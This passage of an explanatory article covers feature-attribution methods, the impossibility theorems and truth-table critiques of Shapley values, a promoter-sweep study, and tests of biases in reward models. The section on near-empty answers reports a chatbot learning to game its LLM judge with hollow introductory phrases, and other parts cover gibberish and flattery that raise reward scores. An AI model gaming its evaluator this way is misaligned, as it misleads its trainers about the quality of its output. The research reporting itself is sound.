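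The result also depends on the baseline. For the same model and input, replacing the baseline (0,0,0) with the average of all eight inputs changes the Shapley values to about 0.08 for x₁, 0.08 for x₂ and 1.46 for x₃. x₃, which seemed irrelevant before, is now by far the most important feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of v(S) is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also treats it as more important than the rule for dividing the total.

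Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The table requires no baseline, but it doubles in length with every added feature. Exact Shapley values generally have the same problem, since the number of sets S doubles too. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets, which makes attribution possible for models far too large to sweep.

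### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail badly for any complete and linear method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of single-feature functions.

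The theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Let specificity be the worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity the worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

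A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, so it does just as well.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the output rises near x. Changing the function only far from x can shift the baseline average enough to give the attribution any value, and the output still rises near x. A function that falls near x can be changed in the same way, so the two functions can have the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

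The theorem requires a baseline that includes points outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a type of model flexible enough to bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attribution works perfectly for them. The proof also assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and the gradient answers this kind of question correctly for a small enough neighbourhood.

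Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine. Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be dropped, and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The three-feature example shows why that inference can be wrong.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that trained models behave this badly, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used individual features in 20 test examples to test whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but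 every method was near random on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues used a small sweep to get the correct answers. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, varied that feature in even steps across a range around its original value, and ran the network on every copy. This takes 200 runs for an example with ten features. Their SHAP estimates for tabular data took up to 50,000 runs, because they used 500 sets of features and 100 training examples to fill in the missing features. For these two questions, the sweep took fewer runs and was correct by definition.

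They also calculate how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the feature can move by up to δ, and the smallest change in output that matters is ε. If the researcher tries n random values, the chance of detecting an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, the researchers put the cost of a 90% chance at roughly 20,000 runs, because it grows exponentially with the number of features. When features take only a few values, a researcher can try every combination and be certain.

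Sweeps don't avoid every problem with attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, which reverses the ranking. A sweep also describes only the model it was run on, so retraining the model could change its results too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring the group instead.

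### Shapley values checked against truth tables

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, used a sweep to test Shapley values. They considered every model that takes four yes-or-no features and gives a yes-or-no answer. Four such features allow 16 inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible models. They left out the two that always give the same answer and calculated exact Shapley values for all 16 inputs to each of the others, 1,048,544 cases in total. Their baseline was the model's average output over all inputs.

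They compared these values with a logical definition of relevance. For a given input, fixing certain sets of features guarantees the model's answer, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose the guarantee if any feature were removed.

In their main example, the model outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. For the input (0,0,0,0), knowing that x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0 guarantees the output of 0, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172, and the other three have −0.120 each. This is because all three inputs in the truth table with an output of 1 have x₁ = 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

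| Problem | Models with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature scores above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature scores highest of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Scores here are compared by absolute value. The middle column gives the percentages that Marques-Silva and Huang report, which count a model if it has the problem on any of its 16 inputs. But an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in only a tenth of all cases. The sweep also gives every truth table equal weight, and most are arbitrary patterns that nobody would train a model to learn. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that models with these problems exist for any larger number of features. The proof constructs these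 models, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example. A model with two binary features outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. At (1,1), x₁ alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ gets 0.25. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises the average output by 0.25 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is known to be 1, so the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues describe the same fault in continuous models, so it isn't limited to binary features.

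Defenders of Shapley values don't seem to have published a detailed reply to the truth tables. The critics report and answer some objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), including that relevance and Shapley values are different measures of importance. They reply that a measure can't be useful if it gives zero to a feature that is essential to a prediction and the highest value to one that plays no part in it.

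The objection is mathematically sound. Shapley values guarantee a zero for a feature that never affects the output, and x₁ in the four-feature example affects it on some inputs. But people usually read the values as describing one prediction, and the critics' examples are misleading for that purpose.

Other defences appeal to experience. Létoffé and colleagues quote the argument that SHAP has contributed to significant discoveries in science and business and that its original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Citations show that many researchers find SHAP useful, but not how often its explanations are right. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes a more modest position, accepting such criticisms as guidance for research but objecting to the idea that nobody should use a method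 until its target is perfectly defined.

The disagreement has narrowed since 2023, when Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanations fundamentally flawed. Létoffé and colleagues now blame the usual choice of v(S), not Shapley's formula. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as expected.

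They compared rankings from the new version and from SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was between 0 and 0.53 on nine datasets, and 0.84 and 0.70 on the other two. Their description of the results as showing essentially no correlation is too strong for those two, although they have only four and six features, so some overlap in the top five is unavoidable.

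A drawback of the new definition is that, to confirm that a set of features guarantees an output, a program has to show that no input sharing those features gives a different output. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of inputs, which weakens the guarantee.

### Sweeping the letters of a promoter

Genetics allows a more practical comparison, because a short piece of DNA is a realistic input with few possible changes. Dash and Bornelöv (2025), in *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, applied both approaches to the model Camformer. Camformer takes a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is, and returns one number, the predicted activity. It was trained on about 6.7 million random promoters tested in yeast.

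Each promoter has a variable section of about 80 letters, and each letter has three alternatives, which gives about 240 single-letter variants. Dash and Bornelöv ran the model on all of them, much as other researchers have done with amino acids in proteins. They scored each original letter by averaging the changes in predicted activity from its three replacements and reversing the sign. If the replacements lower the predicted activity by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the letter scores +1.0.

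Dash and Bornelöv compared their sweep results with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses gradients at a network's internal layers to highlight important regions of the input. Grad-CAM needs far less computation because it doesn't run the model on 240 variants. The two methods mostly highlighted the same motifs, the short DNA patterns to which regulatory proteins bind, but the motifs from the sweep appeared better defined. The comparison is rough because they judged this from plots and don't report a measure of agreement.

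The sweeps also helped show that a motif's effect depends on its surroundings. In the test promoters, the IME1 motif appeared 2,177 times without the UME6 motif and 365 times with it. In the sweeps, IME1 had a neutral or slightly positive effect by itself but a strongly negative one alongside UME6. The two motifs are similar and can overlap, which may account for part of this difference. A sweep around a single promoter would not have revealed the difference, because the researchers had to compare IME1 across many promoters.

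A sweep of every single-letter change becomes a form of attribution once the researcher averages the effects of the three replacements at each position. Sarpong and Commey classify methods that change an input and rerun the model as perturbation-based attribution, and this sweep is a thorough version of that. Averaging discards differences that the full list of 240 results keeps. If one replacement raises activity by 2 and the other two each lower it by 1, the letter scores zero even though every replacement affects activity.

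The sweep doesn't need an artificial baseline. Many gradient-based methods use an all-zero input as the baseline, which in Camformer's encoding would mean a promoter made only of unknown letters. Dash and Bornelöv removed promoters with more than three unknown letters from the training data, so the model never learned to handle such an input. Each of the 240 variants in the sweep is ordinary DNA that a laboratory could make and test.

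A sweep that changes one feature at a time can miss features that matter when any one of them is enough to produce the full output, a problem called saturation. Suppose a promoter contains two copies of a motif and either copy is enough for full activity. Damaging one copy has no effect because the other still works, so the sweep gives both a score of zero. The same happens with a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. At (1,1), changing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but with a baseline of (0,0) each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. Shapley attribution is more useful here because it also includes the case where both features are absent.

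A sweep of all two-letter changes could detect some of these cases. It would take 28,440 runs for each promoter, which is feasible for a small model. But a motif that tolerates one or two wrong letters could still go undetected.

### Other ways to explain a reward model

Feature attribution adds nothing to the vocabulary sweeps of reward models described earlier. Each answer in those sweeps is a single token and the prompt is fixed, so only that token can receive credit for the score. A complete attribution method gives the token its score minus the baseline's, which ranks the vocabulary in the same order as the sweep. Methods that explain how reward models score full-length answers are more useful alternatives.

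A contrastive explanation compares an answer with edited versions of it. The researcher chooses a quality such as politeness or factual detail, asks a language model to change that quality in one of two answers, and checks whether the reward model's preference reverses. This can show whether a slightly ruder answer would have lost, which a list of single words can't. But the researcher has to decide which qualities to test, whereas the vocabulary sweep revealed low scores for words such as "Muslims" even though no one had suspected that problem.

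Edits also tend to change more than the researcher intended. Rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators (RATE) address this by rewriting an answer twice. Suppose a short answer with typing errors scores 2.0, and a language model's longer version scores 2.9. Some of the 0.9 increase may come from correcting the errors. The language model then shortens its long version, and the result scores 2.4. Neither rewrite contains typing errors, so the effect of length is 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5. Averaging this effect over many answers estimates how much the reward model favours length.

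RATE can measure the causal effect of a quality such as length, which doesn't vary among one-token answers. It works only if the two rewrites introduce similar side effects. It also gives an average effect, so unlike a sweep, it doesn't identify the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built reward models from Llama 3 models whose scores come from a list of readable features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 50 million text sequences, attached it halfway through the language model and discarded the later layers. The reward is

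r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a weight learned from human preferences. Because this is a plain sum, each term is exactly that feature's Shapley value when the baseline is "all features off", so many of the earlier difficulties disappear.

To find out what each feature represents, the researchers had GPT-4o describe the texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. Changing a feature's weight affects only the answers that activate the feature. In a test, changing the weights of safety-related features shifted the rewards on the target data as expected and had little effect on other data.

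This method shows which internal concepts contributed to a score, while a sweep shows only the score. But it doesn't show which words activated a feature, and the feature descriptions may be incomplete because GPT-4o receives only a sample of texts. It also requires building a new reward model, whereas a sweep works on any existing one that returns raw scores. The two methods could be combined by running every token through such a model and recording the features as well as the reward.

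OpenAI's method produces an explanation in ordinary language. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for a rubric, or written set of grading rules, that reproduces a reward model's preferences. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to choose between pairs of answers. A rubric scores higher when these choices match the reward model's more closely, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write higher-scoring rubrics.

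They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. According to the rubrics, the first model rewards answers that accept the user's premise and answers that give concrete results, such as code or lists, even if those results contain minor inaccuracies. The second rewards short, direct answers and penalizes invented details. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so these differences may not be due only to their preferences.

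For a third reward model, which compares web pages, the rubric put appearance above function. In one example, the model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons didn't work. A vocabulary sweep couldn't reveal this preference, or a tolerance for minor errors in otherwise useful answers, because a single token has no layout or line of reasoning.

For the model based on ordinary users, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, compared with about half for random choices. The rubrics therefore capture much of the reward model's behaviour but leave roughly a quarter of its choices unexplained. Different rubrics could also reach the same agreement, so a good match doesn't prove that the reward model uses the stated criteria.

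A rubric is also limited to criteria that a language model proposes and that affect enough answers to improve the match. A rule such as "penalize the word 'semesters'" would almost never change the result, so the search is unlikely to find it. A vocabulary sweep would find the penalty in a few minutes, but couldn't show whether it affects the score of a full-length answer containing the word.

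## Whether findings on one-word answers hold for realistic answers

The main objection to vocabulary sweeps of reward models is that these models learn mostly from comparisons of complete replies, so their scores for single tokens may be a by-product of that training, with no effect on any chatbot.

Reward models respond consistently to one-word answers. Their scores depend on the question in sensible ways, and the contrast between Llama-based and Gemma-based models appeared across 54 wordings. A single word is also a sensible reply to a question that asks for one. But these results cover only one-word answers, and the same models might treat the same words differently in a paragraph.

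Whether a result matters in practice depends on whether the input could ever reach the model, whether the pattern persists in longer text, and whether it affects a chatbot trained on the reward. The same token can meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, a chatbot might well reply "Love", but the word's high score could depend on its being the only word in the answer.

### Tokens that rarely or never appear in text

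Some tokens in a vocabulary can't come from any text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens unreachable. They convert each token to text and run the tokenizer on that text. If the tokenizer returns anything other than the original token, the token is unreachable. For example, Gemma's vocabulary has a token for every possible byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters. The tokenizer always represents the letter "A" with the character token, so the byte token for "A" is unreachable. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable.

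A sweep can still score these tokens if it submits token numbers directly. In use, they can't reach a reward model that receives the chatbot's answer as text, because the tokenizer splits the text again. A researcher can identify most of them without running the reward model, so they are easy to leave out of the ranking.

Other tokens are reachable but rarely appeared in the language model's training text. This happens because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several tokens for Swiss German words because the tokenizer's data included one file of answers to a word game, sorted by dialect.

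Under-trained tokens leave traces in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Many models use separate embeddings for input and output tokens. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding either keeps its small initial values or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo used such signs to pick the 2% of each model's vocabulary that seemed most likely to be under-trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

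| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.4% |

The share was typically between 0.1% and 1% across the models Land and Bartolo tested. These counts miss some under-trained tokens outside the suspicious 2%. For one model, they tested nearly the whole vocabulary and found 191 under-trained tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only that 2%. Four of the ten swept reward models are based on Gemma 2, but the two Gemma models in the table are from the previous generation, so the figures for those four may differ.

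If one per cent of a 256,000-token vocabulary is under-trained, that is 2,560 tokens, enough to fill a list of the twenty highest or lowest scores. But the lists that Christian and colleagues published consist mostly of ordinary words and common programming terms, so under-trained tokens don't explain the high scores of "love" and "freedom" or the low scores of words for minority groups.

A well-trained token can still be an unrealistic answer, such as the word fragment "Emp". The simplest remedy is to keep only whole words when interpreting the ranking, as Christian and colleagues did with their dictionary words. We can learn little about the model's behavior in practice from the low scores for code fragments, because a chatbot is very unlikely to answer a question about the greatest thing ever with one.

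### Searching for longer answers

Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers by swapping tokens to raise or lower the score from Ray2333's Gemma-based model. This search gives some evidence on whether the patterns from the sweep extend beyond single tokens.

Several patterns from the sweep recurred. Meaningless strings of programming terms scored very low whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. Answers that stressed the question's subjectivity scored high on both. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, which fits the general penalty on group names in the sweep. The highest scores were again lower for "worst". Among answers of two or three tokens, the highest score found was 9.4 for "greatest" and 4.6 for "worst".

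In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues cite these results as "preliminary evidence" that findings on single tokens generalize to longer sequences. The evidence is preliminary because the search covered only one model and a few starting points. It also targeted only extreme scores, so it can't show whether the rest of the ranking holds.

The results also suggest that the text around a word can affect the score more than the word itself. "LOVE" scored 4.59 by itself in the sweep, but a short answer made up of "LOVE" and the markers for bold type scored 9.05. The formatting added about 4.5 points, six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle" in the sweep. The highest-scoring short answer to the "greatest" question contained "LIFE", which isn't among the model's 22 highest-scoring single tokens. The top of a one-token ranking is therefore a poor guide to which short answer will score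 highest. The punctuation differed between the "LOVE" and "LIFE" answers, so comparing them doesn't prove that "LIFE" raises the score more than "LOVE" in context.

Longer answers aren't necessarily more realistic, either. Many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical mixtures of emoji, formatting marks and enthusiastic phrases. Christian and colleagues think this probably distinguishes the reward model from a chatbot trained on it. They are uncertain about the "ecological validity" of their findings, or how well the results describe reward models in ordinary use. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random strings of tokens score far below real answers, but that some meaningless text can score above real answers. In one case, this happened only when the model received the whole text.

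### Biases that appear in full answers

Other researchers have started from realistic answers and changed one quality at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They tested two Gemma-based and two Llama-based reward models, all trained on the same preference data. For each quality, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in that quality, using RATE's double rewriting to limit side effects. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

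The reward models preferred the answer with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. A strong preference isn't necessarily an error. People liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The average disagreement rate over all five qualities was 39.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement must come from the human labels, because three people may be nearly evenly split on two answers with the same content.

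Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the presence of a bias had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences but −0.12 with people's. A slight imbalance in the training data may therefore become a much stronger preference in the model. The same process could turn a slight excess of group names in rejected answers into a general penalty on those names, as Christian and colleagues suspect.

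Further training on examples in which the biased answer loses reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the models' preference rates were already close to or below people's.

These results don't confirm or contradict the vocabulary sweeps, because most of these biases can't affect the score of a single token.

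### Identity statements and the source of bias

The low scores for group names are the most worrying result of the vocabulary sweeps, so it would be useful to know whether they persist in full answers. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They added a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of an answer and measured how a reward model's preference changed.

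They began with a Llama 2 model they had trained on questions and answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit. When two answers were identical except that one included "I am a woman.", the model preferred that one 98.8% of the time. It preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." to "I am white." about 79% of the time. The statements could also outweigh differences in quality. The model normally agreed with the human preference on 79% of pairs, but adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered this by 18 percentage points.

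The direction of the bias depended on the training data. The table shows the general trends across the trained models, but the results were less consistent for race than for gender.

| Training data | Gender statements, most preferred first | Race statements, most preferred first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, ranked by votes | woman; then man or no statement | black; Hispanic; white; no statement |
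| Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers | no statement; woman, with man equal or slightly lower | no statement and white about equal; Hispanic; black |

The Anthropic result resembles the low scores for "Black people" and similar terms in the sweeps, and the Reddit result is the opposite. If scores for words that name groups also differ this way between datasets, the penalty comes from particular preference datasets rather than from reward models in general. However, saying that the speaker belongs to a group is different from mentioning the group. Kumar and colleagues also note that statements of group membership look unnatural in a chatbot's answer, which may be why models trained on Anthropic's data preferred answers without them.

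Kumar and colleagues' results don't clearly support Christian and colleagues' suggestion that training for harmlessness causes the penalty on group names. With gender statements, the effect on accuracy was much smaller for models trained only on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data than for those trained on all of it. Kumar and colleagues don't report a comparable summary for race.

Kumar and colleagues' results also appear to conflict with the finding that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Before preference training, the base models in their study had different preferences. For example, one preferred answers with "I am white." to those with "I am Hispanic.", and another had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, they all had similar preferences. In the agency and communion experiments, however, a gap between Llama and Gemma usually remained.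 Both results could be right if the Reddit data contains a strong signal about who is speaking, while ordinary preference data hardly distinguishes agency from communion. The reward models were also built differently. Kumar and colleagues' models compare two answers in one input, whereas those in the vocabulary sweeps score one answer at a time.

### The same problem in toxicity classifiers

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in toxicity classifiers, such as hate-speech detectors. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes early work that found words for ethnic, religious and sexual groups appeared much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so classifiers learned to treat the words as signs of abuse. The researchers tried to correct this by adding harmless comments containing those words to the training data. Later work found that a classifier based on the language model BERT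 gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to their context.

Lucas Dixon and colleagues developed a set of sentence templates in 2018 to measure the bias. According to *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), the templates included "I am", "Hug" and "I hate", each followed by a blank for an identity term. A fair classifier should score "I am" similarly whichever term follows it. The method resembles a small sweep because it puts every term on a list into the same sentence and compares the scores. The sentences are short and artificial, but they give each word a context.

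*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that results from synthetic sentences may not be accurate for real comments, and that a fixed list of terms can't capture the many ways people discuss identity. Its dataset contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, which people labelled for toxicity. They also labelled 450,000 of the comments for the identities mentioned. With such data, a researcher can check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on real comments about one group than about another.

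The history makes the explanation for the reward models' low scores more plausible, because classifiers learned a similar penalty from a similar imbalance and applied it to whole comments. But it doesn't prove that reward models do the same. A toxicity classifier has one narrow task, and an abusive comment may be only a few words long. A reward model's score depends on many qualities of a much longer answer, so a penalty on one word could be too small to change the result.

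### When a high score changes a chatbot

A chatbot trained on a reward model might never use a token, even if the reward model gives that token a high score in every context. In the formula for the best policy given earlier, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β · r), where r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model.

Suppose a rare token has a reward of 4.5 and a base probability of 10⁻⁹, while a common word has a reward of 3 and a base probability of 0.1. After training, the ratio of their probabilities is

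(10⁻⁹ / 0.1) · exp( β · (4.5 − 3) ) = 10⁻⁸ · exp(1.5β)

The rare token overtakes the common one when this ratio exceeds 1, which requires β > ln(10⁸) / 1.5, or about 12.3.

| β | Probability of the rare token relative to the common word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 22 million |
| 5 | 1 to 55,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 31 |
| 12.3 | about equal |
| 15 | 59 to 1 |

A β of 12.3 means a penalty of about 0.08 per unit of KL divergence. Developers sometimes use weaker penalties, so the formula doesn't rule out the rare token.

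In practice, the chatbot would still be unlikely to learn it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the chatbot produces during training. If each answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being the rare token, ten million answers would have only a 1% chance of including it. The formula describes the result of perfect training, which would find the token however rare it is. Real training could find the token only if it became more likely for some other reason, such as similarity to a word the chatbot already uses.

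Low scores can matter more than high ones, depending on the word. A penalty on ".assertFalse" changes almost nothing because a chatbot would hardly ever give that answer, but words for religious or ethnic groups are common in ordinary answers about history or politics. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and equally good, but one loses half a point for mentioning a group. That answer becomes about 0.6 times as likely as the other with a β of 1, and about 150 times less likely with a β of 10. A penalty far too small to stand out in a vocabulary sweep could therefore have a large effect on a chatbot, if it applies in full answers.

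### Near-empty answers that earn a reward

Chatbots do sometimes learn to give very short, useless answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. They were training a language model on questions with known answers, and another language model judged whether each reply was correct, given the question and the correct answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became generic phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking them as correct.

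Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve judges with ten near-empty replies, some just a single punctuation mark or a blank space. They used five sets of questions covering mathematics and general reasoning. None of the replies contained an answer, so a reliable judge would reject them all. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case for one reply on one set |
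|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models were leading or widely used when the researchers tested them, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. Larger models weren't always more reliable. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far more of the replies than the 7-billion-parameter one. Asking a judge to reason before deciding improved its results on some sets of questions and worsened them on others.

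In the failed training run, a degenerate input became a realistic one. The model would rarely have given such a reply before training, but the judge rewarded it, so training made it the usual reply. The model settled on introductory phrases rather than punctuation marks. Many complete solutions begin with such a phrase, so the model was already likely to write one and only had to learn to stop there. The same judge would have rewarded a lone punctuation mark about half the time or more on most sets of questions, but an answer is much less likely to start with one. This fits the calculation with β, in which a reward has the most effect on answers that are already fairly likely under the base model.

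The acceptance rates can't be applied to the reward models in the vocabulary sweeps. These judges compare the reply with a correct answer and output yes or no, whereas those reward models output a score without being given a correct answer. A yes-or-no judge also gives any useless reply it accepts the same full reward as a perfect solution, but a scalar reward model can rank that reply far lower.

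As a fairly simple remedy, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as incorrect. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges on the combined data. The smaller of the two new judges accepted near-empty replies only 0.1% of the time, even though the test replies weren't in its training data, and it agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did. A developer who found an undesirable high score in a vocabulary sweep could try the same approach by adding examples in which the high-scoring token loses.

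### A direct test of the one-token rankings

One could settle the objection by comparing a word's rank in a vocabulary sweep with its effect on the score of a full answer, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. It wouldn't take much compute. Putting each of 1,000 words into 200 realistic answers takes 200,000 runs, fewer than a sweep of Gemma's vocabulary, though the longer answers would make each run slower.

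For the "greatest thing" question, a researcher could write answers of a few sentences that name one thing and give reasons for choosing it, then replace the named thing with each word in turn. Averaging each word's scores over all the answers would give a second ranking, and Kendall's tau would measure how well it agrees with the ranking from one-word answers. The reasons would need to be fairly general, because an argument written for "love" may make no sense for "freedom". If a language model wrote new reasons for every word, the scores would also reflect how good those reasons were.

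Group names need a separate test because people rarely give them as answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. A researcher could take ordinary answers about festivals, migration or medicine, swap one group's name for another's where the facts allow it, and record the change in score. Comparing each answer with a version that names no group would show whether the reward model penalizes the mention itself. If group names that rank low in the sweep also lower the scores of harmless full answers, the reward model has a fault that could affect chatbots. If they don't, the low ranks probably apply only to one-word answers.

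Reward models suitable for comparing one-word and realistic answers already exist. Christian and colleagues scored every one-word answer with two Skywork reward models, one based on Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters and one on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured biases in full answers for two models with the same base models, sizes and training data. Anyone with a copy of a reward model can check its scores on realistic answers by running the model on them, whereas biologists need a laboratory to check a predicted effect.
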